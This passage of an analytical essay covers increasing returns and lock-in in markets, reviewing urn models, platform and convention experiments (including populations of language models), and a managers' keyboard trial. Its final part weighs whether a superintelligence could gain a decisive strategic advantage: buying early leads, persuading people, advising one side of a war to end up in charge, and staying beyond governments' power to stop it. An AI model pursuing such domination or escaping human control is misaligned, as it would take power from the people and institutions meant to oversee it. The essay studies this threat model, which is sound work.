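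The same thing happens for any fixed weight on the crowd below 100 percent, but the speed depends on the weight. If *w* is that weight and *n* is the number of choices so far, the gap between A's share and its natural 15 percent shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −(1 − *w*). B takes the lead after about 520 choices when *w* is 0.5 and after about 390,000 when *w* is 0.9. Planting twice as many early choices doubles both numbers, so in this model a larger push delays B's lead proportionally but doesn't prevent it.

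For many products, 390,000 customers is the whole market. A sponsor might therefore profit before the correction occurs, and van de Rijt accepts that someone who manipulates popularity figures could do so.

The correction also depends on whether people can find the better option. In another version of the experiment, each participant saw only what two earlier participants had chosen. If both had chosen A, the computer recorded another vote for A without asking. The worse option then locked in for two of the seven choices. A shop with limited shelf space, or a newspaper that covers only the leading candidates, could have a similar effect. A sponsor would probably gain more from controlling what people see than from adding a large number of false votes.

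All of these trials leave out the main force in Arthur's market, which is that a product becomes more useful as more people adopt it. A song does not sound better because other people downloaded it, so a listener loses nothing by ignoring the chart, whereas someone who ignores the standard that everyone else uses may lose a great deal. The fact that false leads did not last in a music chart is therefore weak evidence about network effects.

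### Platforms that pay more when others join

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested network effects directly in 2009. In their experiment, 80 participants in groups of four chose between two platforms over 15 rounds, according to Hossain's university in Hong Kong (HKUST, 2010). A participant's earnings depended on who else had joined the same platform. For the first third of the rounds, only one platform was open, usually the worse one.

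The head start made no lasting difference. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes the result that in 60 such markets, no group stayed stuck on the worse platform. When the better platform arrived second and charged a higher fee, it took four rounds to reach 90 percent of the market. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) reports a later experiment in which markets again tipped to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality.

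This is the clearest experimental evidence against buying a lead for a worse product, but the setting made it easy for participants to leave the worse platform. Four people can coordinate much more easily than millions can. The participants knew what each platform would pay, and they could switch every round without losing an old machine, a film collection or years of training. The platforms also had no owners who could cut prices to keep users. Halaburda and colleagues make this last point about the experiment, because in their own model either platform can win once both set prices strategically.

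Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 Norwegian students. Each market had four players, two like buyers and two like sellers. After fees, each player earned 9 if all four used the better platform and 7 if all four used the worse one. With these payoffs the better platform again won, holding more than 80 percent of the market after the eighth round, but a small change to the payoffs reversed the result.

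Heggedal and Helland then raised a single payoff from 8 to 19. It went to a buyer who stayed on the worse platform with both sellers when the other buyer left, or to a seller who stayed with both buyers when the other seller left. Staying was already the best response in that situation, so under standard theory the change should make no difference. But the better platform's share was below 30 percent in the last ten of the 45 rounds. They attribute this to simple learning, in which people repeat whatever has recently paid well. They also found that starting on the worse platform made it harder for groups to reach the better one.

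The result suggests that the owner of a worse platform could defend it by promising to reward users who stay when others leave. Like the contingent contracts that Farrell and Klemperer discuss, such a promise would cost nothing if nobody left. But some people in the experiment kept leaving, so an owner would have had to pay.

Irreversible choices create another obstacle. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Joslin, 2016) tested a model in which people cannot take back a move and do not know how much others want to switch. Participants readily followed others but were more reluctant to go first than the theory predicts. *The Qwerty Phenomenon* adds that earlier studies rejected lock-in because they ignored people's preference for what they already have. Both tendencies make an early lead more valuable than it was in Hossain and Morgan's markets.

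### Minorities that overturn a convention

In some experiments, researchers wait until a group has settled on a convention, then plant a minority committed to an alternative. Damon Centola and colleagues did this with human groups in 2018. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, report that those experiments support a threshold of about 25 percent of the group, above which the alternative takes over. Theoretical models put the threshold between 10 and 40 percent. Thresholds observed outside the laboratory vary more, from 30 to 40 percent for gender conventions in corporate leadership down to 0.3 percent for some linguistic and social changes.

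Ashery and colleagues ran a similar test on populations of language models from 2023 and 2024. In each interaction, two agents separately chose a name from a short list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its own last few interactions, and nothing told it that it belonged to a larger group. Whole populations still settled on a single name. The researchers then added agents that always used the other name, and looked for the smallest number that could convert everyone else:

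| Model | Population | Agents needed to overturn the stronger name | Agents needed to overturn the weaker name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The "stronger" name is the one that populations of that model choose more often when they start without a convention. The zero for Llama 3.1 means the population abandoned the weaker name without outside pressure. At the other extreme, overturning Llama 2's stronger name required a group making up two thirds of the population.

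Unlike the field trials, this experiment measures whether one side wins outright. Once the committed group was large enough, the whole population switched, so someone who knew the threshold could have confidently predicted the outcome. But the thresholds differ so much that knowing the one for a particular model, or for humans, would be little help in predicting another model's.

Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed the likely winner either. In 10,000 first choices, Llama 3.1 agents picked the two names almost equally often, 5,079 times against 4,921. Yet all 40 populations of these agents settled on the same name. The bias appeared only after agents began to react to one another, and at the second interaction they leaned slightly towards the name that would lose. A planner could have found the likely winner by running a trial population first, but a trial would not always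 give a clear answer, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's populations chose the stronger name in only 26 of 40 runs.

Overturning a convention may also take more people in a larger population. In Arthur's market, a lead of about 20 adopters is enough however many people arrive later. If overturning a convention takes a committed quarter of the population, a planner would need 250,000 people in a group of one million. This is an extrapolation, because Ashery and colleagues tested thresholds only in groups of 24 and 48. Acting before a convention exists should take much less effort, as the urn calculation also suggests. In the mathematical model that Ashery and colleagues use for comparison, a small initial bias towards one name is enough to make the whole population settle on it.

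### Managers who know about lock-in

The argument from foresight assumes that people who understand lock-in will act on what they know. Camuffo, Gambardella and Kazemi (2025), in *Internal Initial Conditions and Path Dependence*, tested this in two online randomised trials based on the history of the QWERTY keyboard. According to Bocconi's *Awareness alone is not enough to escape*, the participants were managers who had to imagine they were Christopher Latham Sholes, the typewriter's inventor, and choose one of three keyboards. The first hardly ever jammed but was very slow. The second was a compromise. The third jammed easily but allowed much faster typing, and would become the best choice if the technology improved.

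One group of managers received no further information. A second read a warning that a keyboard is difficult and expensive to replace once it has spread. A third read the warning and a message that the technical problems might get worse, and a fourth read the warning and good reasons to expect engineers to solve them.

Most managers chose the keyboard that was safest in the short term. Neither the warning alone nor the warning with a pessimistic message changed this. A significant share chose the keyboard with the best long-term prospects only when the warning came with a hopeful message. Camuffo and colleagues attribute these results to loss aversion, the tendency to give immediate losses more weight than later gains. Telling managers that they could not undo a mistake may even have made the safe option more attractive.

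The researchers also ran simulations in which AI models made the choice. The models understood the instructions when they read the problem carefully, but they too moved towards the safe keyboard when the time horizon was shorter or the immediate losses were more prominent.

The experiment suggests that sponsors who understand increasing returns will pay for an early lead only if they also believe the technology will improve. The managers got that belief from the hopeful message, whereas GE's executives had to form their own view of what reactors would cost. The same encouragement might make a manager just as willing to take the risk on a technology that will never improve, such as a keyboard that will always jam.

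## What superhuman foresight would add

Most managers in the keyboard trial chose the safe design even after reading a warning about lock-in, but a better planner might have chosen differently. The extreme case is a *superintelligence*, an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Writers on the risks of AI expect such a system to win contests against people, even though nobody could say in advance how it would win. If they are right, the outcomes of markets like Arthur's have depended on luck only because the planners so far have been human.

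### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* makes the argument with chess. An amateur watching Garry Kasparov play a lesser grandmaster can only guess that each player will make the move the amateur thinks is best. The amateur therefore predicts both players' moves in the same way, but still expects Kasparov to win. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on AI risk, replaces Kasparov with the chess program Stockfish 17 and extends the claim to AI systems acting in the world. It argues that as these systems get smarter, people become worse at predicting their actions but better at predicting that they will reach their goals.

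Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge. In its example, an observer assigns a probability to each move the chess computer Deep Blue might make, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer has the same expectations about either player's next move. But a surprising move by Deep Blue probably means it has found something the observer missed, while a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

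In a market with increasing returns, a superintelligence would notice that a lead was about to become self-sustaining and buy it while it was cheap. In Arthur's two-type market, A's owner pays less than half as much to buy the lead from a level start as to buy it once B is 10 ahead. An outsider could not predict which market the superintelligence would enter or which customers it would pay, but would expect it to win.

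Arbital allows an exception for domains so simple and closed that people already know the best play, as most adults do in tic-tac-toe. Arthur's market is such a domain once the owner knows the payoff table, because a little arithmetic then guarantees a win. A superintelligence with the same table could not win more often. Its extra intelligence would help only with problems the table doesn't solve, such as estimating the payoffs and predicting how rivals will respond.

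The starting position also limits what intelligence can do. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts the chess program AlphaZero at about 3500 on the Elo rating scale and a typical grandmaster at 2500. A player rated 1,000 points higher has an expected score of 99.7 percent. But a pawn is worth about 200 rating points, and starting without its queen would lower AlphaZero's effective rating to about 1500, so the grandmaster would have the expected score of 99.7 percent.

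This arithmetic probably overstates the machine's advantage. It implies that AlphaZero could start five pawns down and still be level with the grandmaster. But Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) puts the handicap that chess programs can now give top humans at about 2.4 pawns, up from less than one when a computer first beat the world champion in 1997. A planner facing a rival with a very large installed base may be too far behind for better foresight to make up the difference, like a chess program playing without its queen.

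### Decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to make complete world domination possible. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he argues that an AI project might gain one if its abilities rose very quickly. This involves another kind of increasing returns, because an AI system that is good at AI research can make itself better at it.

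Katja Grace (2014) led an online discussion of the idea in *Superintelligence 7*. One participant, Paul Christiano, agreed that a very fast rise in ability would probably produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised everyone else. Without such a jump, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. If a team with a billion-dollar budget became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries.

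Christiano's exception is a sudden change in what resources are worth. If AI research capacity went from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent. He thought this was unlikely, and even less likely if people communicated well about what was coming.

Others in the discussion pointed to the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, in which a few hundred men defeated empires of millions. Critics replied that epidemics and many local allies had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that an AI system would have allies too, and that it might advise one side in a war between human factions and be in charge by the end.

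Grace raised a problem with trying to gain this kind of lead early. Until an AI project does most of its own improving, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that rivals are improving at a similar speed. Getting ahead may therefore be hardest in the early period, when gaining a lead would otherwise take the least effort.

### Forecasting chance events

"Foresight" covers four abilities: forecasting chance events, watching the current lead and reacting to it, knowing what each option is worth, and shaping what other people expect. Intelligence improves these abilities by different amounts. The best-known objection to the AI-risk argument is about the first.

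*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases the objection on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, so a forecaster soon loses most of the information in the original measurement. After about ten days, for example, historical averages predict the weather better than forecasts do. More intelligence cannot remove the problem, because nobody can measure anything with perfect precision.

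Heninger (2023) describes a pinball bouncing between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. If the ball hits a disk 0.1 mm to one side of the intended point, the surface there is tilted by 0.005 radians relative to the surface at that point, so the ball's direction after the bounce is off by twice as much, 0.01 radians. After travelling 5 cm to the next disk, the ball is 0.5 mm off course. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five.

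An initial error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, over twelve bounces, reaching 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the player cannot tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. A player who measures the ball's position to 0.1 mm can predict about three bounces ahead. Measuring it a million times more precisely adds only eight or nine bounces.

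Heninger's own example partly answers this objection. Professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at ramps that return it safely, which keeps it away from the disks. They succeed by choosing plans that don't depend on the unpredictable part of the board. A planner can do the same in business, for instance by signing up all the likely distributors so that it doesn't matter which one turns out to be popular.

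Limits on prediction also protect a weaker opponent only if that opponent already predicts almost as well as the limits allow. Kaj Sotala makes this point in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), citing forecasting tournaments in which the best participants predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away, so ordinary forecasters were clearly not at the limit. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 reply to the chaos objection similarly accepts that there is a limit, but not that anyone knows how far away it is.

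Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman apply the objection to long-term planning, arguing that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where everyone has to rely on rules of thumb. They cite Swedish data in which doctors and lawyers had higher cognitive ability than mayors and chief executives. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) replies that finding good rules of thumb is difficult, and that the Swedish data would look the same if leaders needed charisma as well as intelligence. AI Impacts takes chaos seriously but still doubts that people helped by narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

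### How good AI forecasters are

By late 2026, AI systems were about as good as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about politics, economics and current events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals scored 0.26 points per question higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had been ahead by 20.03 points. Individual people still took the top four places but only six of the top ten, down from nine a season earlier.

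The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate test against "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The test's human forecasts date from 2024, so comparing them with answers to newer questions requires a statistical adjustment. Hatch objects to this in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, and his objection has some merit, although his company sells human forecasts. Metaculus's comparison is better evidence because it does not rely on forecasts that old.

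None of this is superhuman yet, and it is unclear how much better any forecaster could get. Astral Codex Ten discusses a 2010 study of American football games and cinema ticket sales, in which prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, had errors only 3 to 6 percent smaller than those of very simple statistical models. Daniel Reeves, a coauthor of the study, thinks most of the remaining error may be impossible to eliminate. That would fit the music experiments, in which hits were harder to predict when listeners could see earlier downloads.

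But sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. On Metaculus's mostly geopolitical questions, professional forecasters improve on simple guessing by about three times as much as the sports markets did. Astral Codex Ten roughly guesses that when skilled human forecasters put an event at 50 percent and it happens, the best possible AI would on average have put it at 54 to 62 percent.

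An outsider with that ability would still be unsure who would win an even contest. An edge of a few percentage points in winning each customer can add up to near certainty, as with the tilted random walk in Arthur's market. An edge in forecasting a single contest doesn't add up, so the planner has to act on what it foresees.

### Watching the lead and reacting

In Arthur's market, an owner can be certain of winning without knowing who will arrive next. Suppose A's owner pays S-types to take A only when A is level or behind. If every S-type accepts, A never falls behind. Each time A moves one ahead, it has a one-in-twenty chance of reaching a lead of 20 before it falls back to level, so it will be level about twenty times, counting the start. Half of the adopters who arrive at those moments are S-types, so the owner makes about ten payments of 2 units each over the roughly 400 adoptions before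 A locks in.

This costs about 20 units, almost twice as much as paying every S-type at the start, but the owner needs to win over only one adopter in forty. It also works well when some S-types refuse the offer:

| Share of S-types who accept when A is level or behind | A's chance of winning, lock-in at 5 ahead | Lock-in at 20 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| One in ten | 66% | 94% |
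| One in four | 86% | over 99.9% |
| Half | 99% | over 99.9% |
| All | 100% | 100% |

A forecaster who knows the whole order of arrival can name the winner before the first adopter arrives, but if the forecaster cannot pay anyone, A still wins only half the time. The forecast is also worth little to an owner who can pay. Paying every S-type at the start already guarantees a win at an average cost of 10.5 units, so a perfect forecast could save the owner at most 10.5 units and could not improve the chance of winning.

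The same reasoning weakens the chaos objection. A player who could correct the pinball's path after every bounce would need to predict only one bounce at a time. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, but that controlling it would require daily adjustments as new uncertainties grew. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein on poker and warfare, where good moves reliably improve the odds even though the outcome stays uncertain.

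More intelligence would help a planner judge the lead correctly and respond quickly. But the planner also needs up-to-date information and a way to act on it, and in many of the real contests it would have had little of either. GE signed the Oyster Creek contract in 1963 and had no finished plant of that size to learn from until the end of 1969, by which time utilities had ordered dozens more. Sony had begun preparing its factory before other manufacturers told it that one hour of recording was too short. In both cases the most important decisions were hard to reverse by the time the company could see their effects.

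### Knowing what each option is worth

The planner also has to choose the right technology and the right amount to spend. Better reasoning helps when the evidence already exists but someone has failed to use it, as Sony failed to use the complaints about recording time. It helps less when nobody has run the necessary trials, since even an optimal learner can abandon the better reactor after a few failures. A superintelligence might need fewer trials and replace some of them with simulations, but what people know about sodium limits how accurately it could simulate a sodium-cooled reactor.

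A planner usually wants answers to conditional questions, such as whether publishers will write more games if the console is cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found them significantly worse at these than at ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and would not say whether the systems were better than an average smart person.

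Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Firms often cut prices when demand is weak, so "if the price falls, sales will probably be low" may be accurate even if cutting the price would raise sales. The planner needs a causal forecast, which compares sales at two prices under the same background conditions. Alexander suggests approximating one by making a separate forecast for every combination of background conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but easy for an AI system. He knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but he knows of no study of how well it works.

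Researchers can test causal forecasts in simulated worlds. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build competing civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see what difference the change makes. An AI system that forecasts well in Freeciv could still fail in a real economy, but the test could measure how much less accurate its causal forecasts are than its ordinary ones. An AI planner could also repeat human planners' mistakes, since the AI models in the keyboard trial's simulations leaned towards the safe design, as the managers did.

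Forecasts are especially poor for AI itself, the technology that matters most for a decisive strategic advantage. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one within months. A planner who underestimated AI progress in the same way would have bid too little for an early lead in it.

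### Shaping what others expect

In several of the models, the easiest way to win is to change what people expect, so a superintelligence that was also extremely persuasive would have a large advantage.

AI Impacts doubts that persuasion can become arbitrarily powerful, and thinks its limit may be fairly low. One way to manipulate someone would be to simulate their brain and test messages on the copy until one worked. But networks of neurons can behave chaotically, and when they do, the simulation would stop matching the real brain in less than a second. AI Impacts has not checked its conclusion against the historical record of brainwashing.

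This argument works better for a single person than for a market. The owner of a new product needs to know which message works better on average, not what any particular customer will do, and it can find out by testing. If 50 percent of people buy after seeing one message and 55 percent after seeing another, showing each message to about 1,600 people would usually be enough to detect the difference. Heninger and Johnson accept that averages stay predictable in many systems whose details are not, but they add that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably.

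Getting buyers to trust the owner of a technology is harder. In the model by Choi and Thum, early buyers avoid a new technology because they expect its owner to charge a high price later. A cleverer owner would have the same problem, possibly a worse one, because buyers would be more confident that it would find the most profitable moment to raise the price. It needs a way to commit to keeping later prices low, such as licensing the technology to competitors. Intelligence might help it think of one, but a contract binds the owner only if a court or someone else can enforce it. Faking early popularity doesn't solve the problem either, because false leads faded in the experiments when people could judge the options for themselves.

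### Opponents who respond

In a real contest, a superintelligence's opponents might change the rules, bring in another player or refuse to play, none of which Stockfish's opponent can do in chess.

Customers and competitors who notice a pattern usually try to profit from it, which changes the pattern. AI Impacts suggests that this makes markets *anti-inductive*, meaning that a regularity tends to disappear once people find it. If a sponsor always bought leads at the same stage, rivals would soon start bidding a little earlier. In the all-pay auction, the better planner has to make its budget unpredictable to avoid this, and it still sometimes loses. Deep Blue's moves, by contrast, are unpredictable because they are better than the ones its opponents would have thought of.

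Governments can take away what a planner has won. Christiano thought an economically dominant AI firm would be significantly more likely to have its productive assets confiscated by force than to get away with stealing the world's resources. Milder measures can matter too, since a ban on selling below cost was enough to change the winner in the two-owner example. A superintelligence could anticipate some of these measures and lobby against them, but it would already need something close to a decisive strategic advantage to be sure of stopping them.

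Other AI systems are probably the most serious obstacle. In November 2026, Alexander estimated that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude were only about six months behind the best specialised forecasting systems. On ForecastBench, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were all statistically level with the superforecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows AI systems from three developers among the top five in a forecasting tournament on 20 August.

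A six-month lead may be long enough to win a market that tips quickly. It would not have been enough in the console contest, where even a full year's head start for Sony left Nintendo with a large share of sales. Once the rival catches up, both players are patient planners, and several equilibria with different winners may be possible. Early position can still matter when both players are far better than any human. In 1,200 chess games against Stockfish, AlphaZero lost 5 of the 600 in which it moved first and 19 of the 600 in which it moved second.

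A single developer could avoid this problem if its system improved so fast that a six-month head start became an enormous lead in ability. Bostrom had this kind of rapid rise in mind. The size of the lead would then make the winner predictable, and the winner might not need increasing returns in any particular market.

### What near-certain victory requires

Near certainty requires several premises to hold at once. If eight independent premises each had a 90 percent chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43 percent of the time. For a 95 percent chance overall, each would need to be about 99.4 percent likely. Real premises are not independent, and a planner can improve its odds by entering only the markets where most of them already hold. Being selective helps much less if the planner has to win a particular market.

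| Premise | Does more intelligence supply it? |
|---|---|
| A lead grows by itself and lasts | No, but a better planner can find markets where this is true |
| The planner notices the chance before others bid up the price | Largely, if the evidence exists |
| It can see the current lead and act before lock-in | Partly: it can react faster, but it still needs access to buyers and enough supply |
| It can pay for the early losses | Not at first, though it may earn or raise the money |
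| It knows what the options are worth | Partly, since some answers require trials that take time |
| Others believe its promises | Partly: it may be more persuasive, but it still needs a way to bind itself |
| No rival has similar ability, money and patience | Only if its own lead in intelligence is very large |
| Nobody with power over the rules takes the prize away | Only partly, unless it is already too powerful to stop |
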